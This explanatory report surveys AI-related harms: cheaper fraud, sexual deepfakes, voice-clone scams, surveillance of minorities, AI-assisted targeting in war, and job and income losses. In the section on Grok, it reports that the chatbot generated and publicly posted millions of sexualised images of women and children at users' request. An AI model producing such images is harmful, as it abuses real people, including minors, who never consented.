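Attackers used to have to choose between mass emails, which cost almost nothing but are easy to recognise, and a personal approach, which works better but takes weeks of labour per victim. Language models weaken this trade-off. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, investment fraudsters use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

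Lower costs spread the harm to more people when the attacker wants money and doesn't care whose it is. In a hypothetical example, a fraudster spends $200 of labour on each person approached, and one in 100 pays. The average victim must lose more than $20,000 for the scheme to make a profit, which protects people without savings. If software cuts the labour to $2 per person, the break-even loss falls to $200, and almost everyone becomes a profitable target.

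If attackers want a particular kind of victim, lower costs lead to more attacks on the same group. Suppose that in a year people make fake sexual images of 1 in 10,000 men and 50 in 10,000 women, and that free software then multiplies both figures by ten. Women are still 50 times as likely to be victims, but the gap in risk grows from about half a percentage point to almost five.

Tailoring can concentrate the harm further, because the software that writes a personal message can also search millions of profiles for recently widowed homeowners, or for every member of a religious minority in a city. One operator can now do work that used to need a staff, which would also help a small group that wanted to kill very many people.

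### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes show real people naked or in sexual acts. The simplest tools, "nudify" apps, take a photograph of someone clothed and paint a plausible naked body over the clothes. A user who wants many pictures of one person can train a small add-on model for a free image generator. About 20 photographs, a good home computer and 15 minutes are enough, according to researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2025 they documented nearly 35,000 such models that anyone could download, 96 percent of which depicted identifiable women. *Artificial intelligence and gendered security*, from the British security research centre CREST, cites the number of models as evidence that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

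A more famous statistic is that 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic and 99 percent of those show women. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* (2026) attributes it to research cited by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026), an Australian project that maps 20 gendered harms of AI, takes it from Australia's online safety regulator. Both figures almost certainly come from a 2023 report with the same numbers by Home Security Heroes, a website that reviewed security products. The report counted 95,820 videos, mostly on pornography sites and dedicated channels, and 94 percent of the people in the pornographic ones worked in entertainment.

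So the statistic describes what was on public websites three years ago, when most victims were actresses and singers. It is weak evidence about pictures that circulate in one school's group chats. It may also miss boys and men, since blackmailers have no reason to publish an image while the victim is still paying. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of such crimes in the United States, says that the victims of sexual blackmail for money are mostly teenage boys. Still, the Oxford count, made two years later with a different method, found nearly the same proportion of women, so the great majority of people in public sexual deepfakes are almost certainly female.

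Surveys are better at showing how common the experience is. One published in 2024 covered more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 percent said that someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them. Thorn, a child protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 and found a rate of about 6 percent. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims within a year. In some of those countries, the rate was as high as one child in 25. These figures could be too low because victims often don't know that an image exists, though people can also misunderstand the question.

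### Nudify apps in schools

Sexual deepfakes have become easier and cheaper to make, and the effect is clearest in schools. A teenager can make them with no skill, little or no money and only the photographs that classmates have already posted. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged two boys in December 2024 over 347 fake images and videos of about 60 girls. In South Korea, about four-fifths of the 682 people police arrested over sexual deepfakes in 2024 were teenagers. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that year, said the sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months.

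Girls with no public profile are now victims of sexual deepfakes, which mainly affected celebrities a few years ago. The victims are still overwhelmingly female. A classmate's deepfake may also be worse for a 14-year-old than an anonymous stranger's is for a film star, because she has to sit in class with the person who made it and the people who have seen it.

### Grok on X

The largest known episode began in late December 2025 on X, Elon Musk's social network. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, has a public account there, and users could ask it to alter other people's photographs. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson,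 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Two organisations estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Period sampled | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
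| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both estimates relied on AI models for most of the sorting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither definition depended on consent, so the totals presumably include some pictures that adults requested of themselves. If only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate were abusive, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, the largest deepfake forum of its time held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

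The figure for children is less certain. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains, scaled its counts up to a total of 4.6 million images, which gives about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which presents the middle of the estimate as a minimum. Because the count includes swimwear, some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of abuse material. The episode was still serious, because users could do in public, with one sentence, what had previously required finding a specialised site, and the victim's own followers could see the result.

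X limited image generation on Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later barred the account from showing real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards, and that its separate app and website kept making sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit material.

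Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia said they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). In September the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation. A European Union ban on nudify tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe's main problem was a missing law, because the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to address such risks. Since May 2026, American platforms have had to remove intimate images, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps, but classmates or colleagues may already have saved copies.

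### Checking the figures on gendered harm

In a UN Women survey of women human rights defenders, activists and journalists, almost one in four had experienced online violence involving AI, and 6 percent said someone had targeted them with deepfakes or other manipulated images (Inter Press Service, *AI is Already Rewriting Reality for Billions of People*, 2026). These women attract more abuse than most, so the figures don't apply to women in general. The gap between the two figures suggests that most of the AI-assisted abuse took other forms, perhaps automated messages or false stories. The Vic Womens Trust mapping includes women withdrawing from public debate because of online abuse, which would leave the public with fewer candidates and reporters.

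UN Women's text and the Australian mapping also cite a study of 133 AI systems in which 44 percent showed gender bias. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 133 systems that people had already reported as biased, and found that 44 percent of these known cases involved gender. The figure therefore can't show what share of all AI systems is biased, and it would be wrong to quote it that way.

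UN Women's claim that language models gave sexist answers about 20 percent of the time has a similar weakness. The figure comes from a 2024 UNESCO study and describes Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. The Australian mapping is most useful as a list of possible mechanisms, such as automated stalking and publishing private addresses. It doesn't rank them by frequency, and it includes speculative harms, such as loss of control of AI systems, alongside ones that already happen every day.

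### Fraud by imitation

Software can imitate a voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media, and then speak any text in that voice. In a "distress" scam, the caller sounds like a grandchild and claims to have crashed a car or been jailed and to need money at once. Fraudsters also fake video calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to scammers after a call in which the colleagues on screen were deepfakes.

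Most fraud has no known connection to AI, so it helps to start with internet crime as a whole. These are the FBI's figures for 2025, with the average calculated over all complaints, including those without a loss:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20 to 29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30 to 39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
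| 40 to 49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50 to 59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints, but people in their forties filed them at a higher rate, roughly 4 per 1,000 people compared with 2.5 per 1,000 for those over 60. The totals differ from the rates because the United States has about 80 million people over 60 and only about half as many in their forties. The average loss, however, rises with every age group.

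A report to Congress by the FTC (2025), the American consumer protection agency, shows the same pattern in 2024. Older adults reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than people under 60, and about 74 percent of their fraud reports involved no loss. When they lost money, the median loss was $900, and $1,650 for people over 80. They were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report losing more than $100,000. Losses of that size made up 5 percent of older adults' reports of a loss but 68 percent of the money they reported losing.

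The age gap in reported losses also varies by type of fraud, which an average over all fraud would hide. Older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support and 36 percent more likely to report losing it to someone posing as the government. They were much less likely to report losing money to fake online shops or job offers.

Older people lose more partly because they have more savings to steal. But a retired person who loses $100,000 has little chance of earning it back, so in disaster research terms they are less exposed and more vulnerable. Reporting may exaggerate the age difference. Relatives or carers file about 16 percent of the reports for people over 80, and they probably step in when the loss is large. The FTC also cites research in which under 5 percent of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau.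 *New FBI Report* (2026), from AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts losses reported to the FTC in 2025 at $4.3 billion for people over 50 and $2.3 billion for younger adults. Together these make up less than half of the $15.9 billion total.

In 2025 the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. People over 60 made 14 percent of these complaints but bore 39 percent of the losses. They lost an average of about $112,000 each, four times the average for everyone else. People over 60 are about a quarter of the population, so their share of the complaints was well below their share of the population. That would probably still be true if every complainant had given an age.

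Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. Distress scams, which get much of the press coverage, accounted for just over $5 million, or about half a percent. But these figures include only cases where the victim noticed or suspected AI, so they leave out voice clones good enough to go unnoticed. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud, which cost over $8 billion in total, don't realise how far AI was involved. Older people lose the most to the AI fraud we know about, but they also lose the most to fraud that doesn't involve AI, so we don't know whether AI has increased their share of all fraud losses.

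Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm to some victims. People under 20 made 11,316 complaints of sexual blackmail in 2025 and lost an average of about $115, while people over 60 made 6,121 and lost about $2,400. Teenagers rank last by money lost, but they are the most likely to be too ashamed to tell anyone, and some have killed themselves. Blackmailers can use fake pictures, because a convincing fake can frighten a teenager as much as a real one.

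Some of the people who carry out the scams are also victims. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency scams using the forced labour of trafficked people.

### Surveillance of minorities

More accurate face recognition makes things worse when a government wants to persecute a minority. The standard remedy for false matches is to collect more photographs of the affected group, and the added accuracy usually makes a system fairer. But collecting more photographs of Uyghurs would help Chinese police find them.

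The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities have detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers carried and found that it treated lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours, as suspicious. Police documents leaked that year show that in one week of June 2017 the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and held another 706 as criminal suspects, together two-thirds of the list.

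Chinese companies have also sold police software that guesses from a person's face whether they are Uyghur. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city far from Xinjiang, had run this check 500,000 times in a month. China's government says the camps were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism, and that all the trainees had left by the end of 2019. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

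AI is probably less to blame than these accounts suggest. Much of the flagging Human Rights Watch found was based on simple rules, and officers typed in a lot of the data by hand. The region also advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year, so the state didn't replace its police with software. The Communist Party decided to treat a whole people as suspects, and cameras and databases let the police follow many more people. In the Dutch benefits scandal, too, policy determined what happened to the people that software helped find.

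Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Israeli checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, scan Palestinians' faces with a system called Red Wolf and may turn back people it doesn't recognise. Israeli settlers in the city don't have to use those checkpoints. In disaster terms, Palestinians have complete exposure to the system and settlers have almost none. Comparing the system's error rates for the two groups would not show this difference. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iranian authorities used drones, cameras and a reporting app to catch women who didn't cover their hair.

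### Migrants and protesters

Similar tools are now used on people a government wants to deport or deter. In 2025 American immigration officers began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it for more than 100,000 scans. The same month the news site 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, and would cancel visas on that basis.

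The government says these tools help it enforce immigration law, and correctly matching someone who has no right to stay is different from persecuting Uyghurs. But a foreign student, unlike a citizen, risks deportation if she criticises the government, and she may stop posting if she knows that software reads her posts. That is a loss to her even if no official ever looks at her file, and no incident database will record it.

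Face recognition has made crowds less protective of protesters' anonymity. In 2019 Moscow police used it to track down Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify attendees and fine them. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest that June anyway, though the turnout doesn't show how many others were deterred.

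### Choosing targets in war

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. They said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that a sample check had found about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb.

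If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The number of them the army attacked isn't public.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its rules forbid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian deaths. The officers' account conflicts with the military's on how carefully people checked the output. The officers spoke anonymously, but six of them described the same practice in detail, and the military has not published records that would settle the matter.

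AI's contribution to civilian deaths is even harder to establish. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 dead, without separating civilians from fighters, and no public list shows which strikes began with a target suggested by AI. The argument that AI raised the toll rests on the number of targets it produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. Without those targets, the bombing might have slowed. But armies have destroyed cities without AI, and commanders who wanted to bomb at that pace could have accepted weaker intelligence.

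The officers' account also suggests that the rules mattered more than the software's accuracy. They said the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, which the army disputes. At a limit of 15, a hundred strikes could kill 1,500 bystanders. A 10 percent error rate would add ten wrongly chosen targets. A lower limit could therefore have saved most of the civilians, far more than a perfect classifier would have.

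In Ukraine, both sides use AI to steer drones over the last stretch to a target if jamming cuts the radio link. A human pilot still picks the target. A 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that this raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The added accuracy can protect civilians or endanger them, depending on what the pilot aims at.

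The United States used AI to help select targets when it attacked Iran in February 2026. The Washington Post reported that the military's Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude, had proposed and ranked hundreds of targets. American commanders said that people made every final decision. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and, according to Iranian officials, killed more than 160 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed American forces working from outdated information about the site. The reports did not establish that AI had suggested the school. An analyst using the same outdated information could have made the same mistake, but someone who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day has less time to catch such errors.

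## Who loses work and income

People can lose their livelihoods to AI even when it works correctly and nobody intends harm. An employer whose software answers the phone well may stop hiring receptionists. To find out who loses in this way, we have to separate three questions that headline writers often conflate: how much of a job AI could do, whether anyone loses work, and how well people recover if they do.

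Economists use "exposure" to mean the overlap between a job's tasks and what AI can do. High exposure can help or hurt a worker. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may take on more clients, but an office whose typists work twice as fast may need only half as many of them.

### How an exposure index is built

The most widely used index comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by OpenAI and outside researchers. They started with a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately gave tasks one of three labels:

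- E0 means that a language model would save little time or make the work worse.
- E1 means that a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- E2 means that a chatbot alone couldn't do this, but extra software built on top of it could.

An E1 task counts in full. An E2 task counts half, because somebody still has to build and pay for the software. Core tasks count twice as much as supplementary ones. Here is a receptionist's job scored this way, with a shortened task list and labels invented for illustration:

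| Task | Weight | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and send confirmations | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Answer calls and pass on messages | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Schedule appointments | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Greet visitors and show them the way | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| File records | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Keep the reception area tidy | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 4.5 |

The receptionist's exposure is 4.5 out of 10, or 45 percent. Counting only the E1 task would give 20 percent, and counting E2 tasks in full would give 70 percent. In the published index, which uses the complete task list, receptionists and information clerks score 58 percent.

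The index doesn't account for how long each task takes, so a score of 45 percent doesn't mean that AI could take over 45 percent of a receptionist's working day. It also doesn't mean that 45 percent of receptionists will lose their jobs.

The labels are also less reliable than the decimal scores suggest. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on only about two-thirds of them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to repeat the rating with three newer models, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models agreed fairly well on purely physical and purely verbal work, but disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with manual work. The ratings therefore support the claim that a secretary is more exposed than a roofer, but an exact score for a ward nurse deserves little trust.

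### Young people looking for a first job

The most influential evidence of actual losses comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a study they first released in August 2025. They tracked 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the index above, and compared workers of different ages.

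Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. If it had also grown by 10 percent in the most exposed occupations, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, about 19 percent fewer.

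Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, while total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss them at a higher rate, and starting pay hardly moved. This loss is easy to miss because layoff counts don't include graduates who were never hired.

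Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at data on how people use the chatbot Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the chatbot, but was flat or rising where users mostly work with it. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Other things happened in 2022, though. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive credit discourages firms from expanding. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have put this forward as a rival explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler point to remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both, along with education, by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

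| Adjusted for | Change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed minus least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the test behind this finding is limited because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Timing is a better reason to doubt the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

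Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the plausible range is from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

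The exposed occupations were also losing ground before ChatGPT. They boomed relative to other jobs during the pandemic, and their advantage peaked in mid-2020. Since then, they have fallen by about 30 points relative to other jobs. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gains, returning the occupations to their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came after that.

ADP's customers may not be typical either. In the government's large American Community Survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points and could easily be zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial firms, but not for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did better than others in the government survey. Some graduates who would once have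 been hired by a bank may now be working in a hospital's billing office. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey could explain part of the difference, but the 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### What late-2026 data show

Results from Europe are similarly mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. In Ireland, an expert group convened by the government noted a fall in employment among the youngest workers but concluded that AI wasn't driving it, according to The Irish Times' *Fall-off in youth employment not driven by AI, report concludes* (2026).

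In the best-known study to find no effect, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out an average effect of chatbots larger than 1 percent on either. But their data end in 2024 and mostly describe people who already had jobs, the group that also looks safe in the American payroll data.

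Unemployment figures for an occupation also miss people who have never had a job. According to TechInformed, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job and can't find work as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

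Few workers report having lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. That 3 percent is fewer than 40 respondents, but the same share of the whole workforce would be about five million people. Workers may not know why a firm let them go, and they can't report jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

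The finding that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment still holds in the second half of 2026. The payroll gap for young people has grown from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. The original headline figure, a 13 percent decline after allowing for shocks to each firm, now looks less reliable because such estimates turned out to be sensitive to how researchers processed the data. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some kinds of office work, but nobody has shown by how much.

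### Women in clerical jobs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, built its own exposure index with a Polish research institute, using nearly 30,000 job descriptions. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that, by this index, 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide are in the category most open to automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. In rich countries, the figure for women is 9.6 percent, nearly three times that for men. The main reason is that women hold most clerical jobs, which involve data entry, scheduling and formatting documents.

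A March 2026 ILO brief reports a starker contrast, with 16 percent of female-dominated occupations in the highest exposure categories, against 3 percent of male-dominated ones. This comparison gives every occupation equal weight, however many people work in it, so the 2025 figures are the better guide to how many women are exposed.

It is harder to show that women have actually lost more work. In the ADP data, women hold more exposed jobs than men at every age, and employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. But ADP's customers employ an unusually large share of people in exposed jobs, especially women, so the national difference may be smaller.

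There is little sign of a loss for older women so far. But the figures for experienced workers in the most exposed occupations combine secretaries with software developers and information systems managers, and growth among the managers could hide a decline among the secretaries. AI wouldn't necessarily be the cause of such a decline, since word processors and online calendars were replacing secretaries long before chatbots. The ILO expects most exposed jobs to change without disappearing. That change can still harm workers if software takes over the interesting duties and leaves clerks with less responsibility and stagnant pay.

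### Workers with little to fall back on

Losing a job hurts some people far more than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research in which displaced older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. People with savings could search for longer instead of taking the first offer.

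Manning and Aguirre turned such findings into a score for 356 occupations that cover 96 percent of American workers. They ranked the occupations by the average of four measures: the typical worker's savings and other liquid wealth, minus unsecured debt; how similar the job's skills are to those of other jobs, especially growing ones; the density of jobs where these workers live; and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. A score of 14 means the average worker in that occupation is better placed than only 14 percent of the workforce.

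Some occupations with similar exposure have very different scores:

| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |
| Software testers | 60 | 97 | 200,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and assistants (not legal or executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

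Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. The people most exposed to AI are mostly well paid and have savings, which an exposure index alone would not show. But 6.1 million are in occupations that are both highly exposed and in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The last three rows of the table account for about five million of them. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that women make up 86 percent of the 6.1 million.

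The total depends on the cutoff. Receptionists score 30, just above the bottom quarter. Including them and the insurance claims clerks, tax preparers and translators with similar scores would raise the total to 7.4 million. The scores are averages for whole occupations, so a marketing manager with debts and a sick child still counts as highly adaptable.

A more basic problem is that the score is based on past job losses, which usually hit one industry or town at a time. A secretary whose skills suit many other office jobs looks adaptable, but if AI takes over those skills in all of those jobs at once, she has nowhere to move. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this. Their index also treats a young workforce as an advantage, which is reasonable for people who have lost a job, but it doesn't measure how well people cope if they can't find a first job. Earlier research on graduates who entered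 the market during recessions found that their pay lagged for years.

### Freelancers and outsourced services

ADP's figures cover full-time employees, so they leave out freelancers, who may be the easiest workers to replace. A client who decides to use a chatbot can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone or give notice.

Studies of online marketplaces found that demand for some freelance work fell within months of ChatGPT's release. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in fields that overlapped with ChatGPT's abilities, such as copywriting, with freelancers in other fields. The first group got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less, and a good record didn't protect them. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong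 Zhu, 2025) found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell by about 21 percent relative to jobs that need manual skills.

Both studies describe 2023, when the models were much weaker. The second also counts advertised jobs instead of income, and a freelancer who loses work on one site may find it elsewhere. Still, AI is a more likely cause here than in the payroll data, because demand fell soon after the release of a product that did the same work, and the comparison groups faced the same interest rates.

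Many freelancers and call-centre workers who serve American and European clients live in poorer countries. In the Philippines, where outsourced services employ nearly two million people, more than 40 percent of women's employment is exposed to AI by the ILO's measure. There is little evidence of job losses there, and the industry was still growing in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. If clients switch to AI, a worker in Manila will typically have less savings and weaker unemployment insurance than an American clerk, and the money saved by replacing her will go to a company in another country.

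Standard exposure indices weren't designed to detect any of this. They are based on how Americans do their jobs. Lund and colleagues note that the underlying database has no separate category even for the data workers AI systems depend on, many of whom are in poor countries.

### When AI helps the weakest worker most

Experiments within particular jobs often have more hopeful results. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, wrote *Generative AI at Work* (2025) with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The agents' employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. It did this in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant solved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled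 agents solved about a third more, while the most skilled got only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

The assistant had learned from past chats which replies worked, so it spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as unaided colleagues with more than six. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) also found that the performance gap between workers narrowed when they gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals doing short writing tasks.

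AI doesn't always help weaker workers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on their results. Owners who had been doing well improved further, and those who had been struggling did worse. The support agents received a ready reply to a specific complaint, whereas the owners had to choose what to ask and which advice to follow. AI therefore seems most likely to help weaker workers when the task is narrow and someone has already worked out good answers.

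This evidence and the payroll data, in which beginners fare worst, can both be true. The support study measured how much beginners gain once they have the job, while the payroll study measured how many get one. A firm can train its new agents faster than before and still recruit fewer of them.

Suppose a call centre has four beginners who each resolve two calls an hour and four veterans who each resolve four, 24 in total. An AI assistant raises each beginner to three calls but doesn't help the veterans. This halves the gap between the two groups and lets the team handle 28 calls an hour. If only 24 come in, the firm can dismiss one veteran and still answer all of them. The remaining workers are then more equal in output, but one person has lost a job, and the saved wages go to the firm's owners, or to its customers if competition forces prices down. If lower prices bring in more calls, the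 firm may keep all eight workers or hire a ninth.

Experienced workers can also lose out, because they have less leverage to ask for a raise if a beginner using AI software is nearly as good as they are. Pay within the job then becomes more equal, partly because the highest pay stops rising.

### Wages and the income from owning things

A country's income goes partly to labour, as wages, and partly to capital, as profits, interest and rent. The average wage equals income per worker multiplied by labour's share. So even if AI raises income per worker by 20 percent, the average wage falls if labour's share drops by more than a sixth.

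Take an economy of 100 working people with a total income of $6 million. Everyone earns the same wage, and ten of the hundred also own all the capital. Now AI raises total income by 20 percent and cuts labour's share from 60 to 45 percent:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $6,000,000 | $7,200,000 | +20% |
| Average income | $60,000 | $72,000 | +20% |
| Labour's share | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
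| Income of each of the 90 who only work | $36,000 | $32,400 | −10% |
| Income of each of the ten owners | $276,000 | $428,400 | +55% |

Average income is $12,000 higher, but nine people in ten are poorer. Nobody has lost a job and all wages are still equal, so neither unemployment figures nor a comparison of workers' pay would show the harm.

Real ownership is only somewhat less lopsided than this. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, although many other workers own some through a pension. Labour's share of income has also been falling for a long time. In American business outside farming, it fell from about 64 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Chatbots can't explain most of that fall, because it came before ChatGPT. Economists attribute it to causes including older kinds of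 automation, trade and the growth of a few dominant companies.

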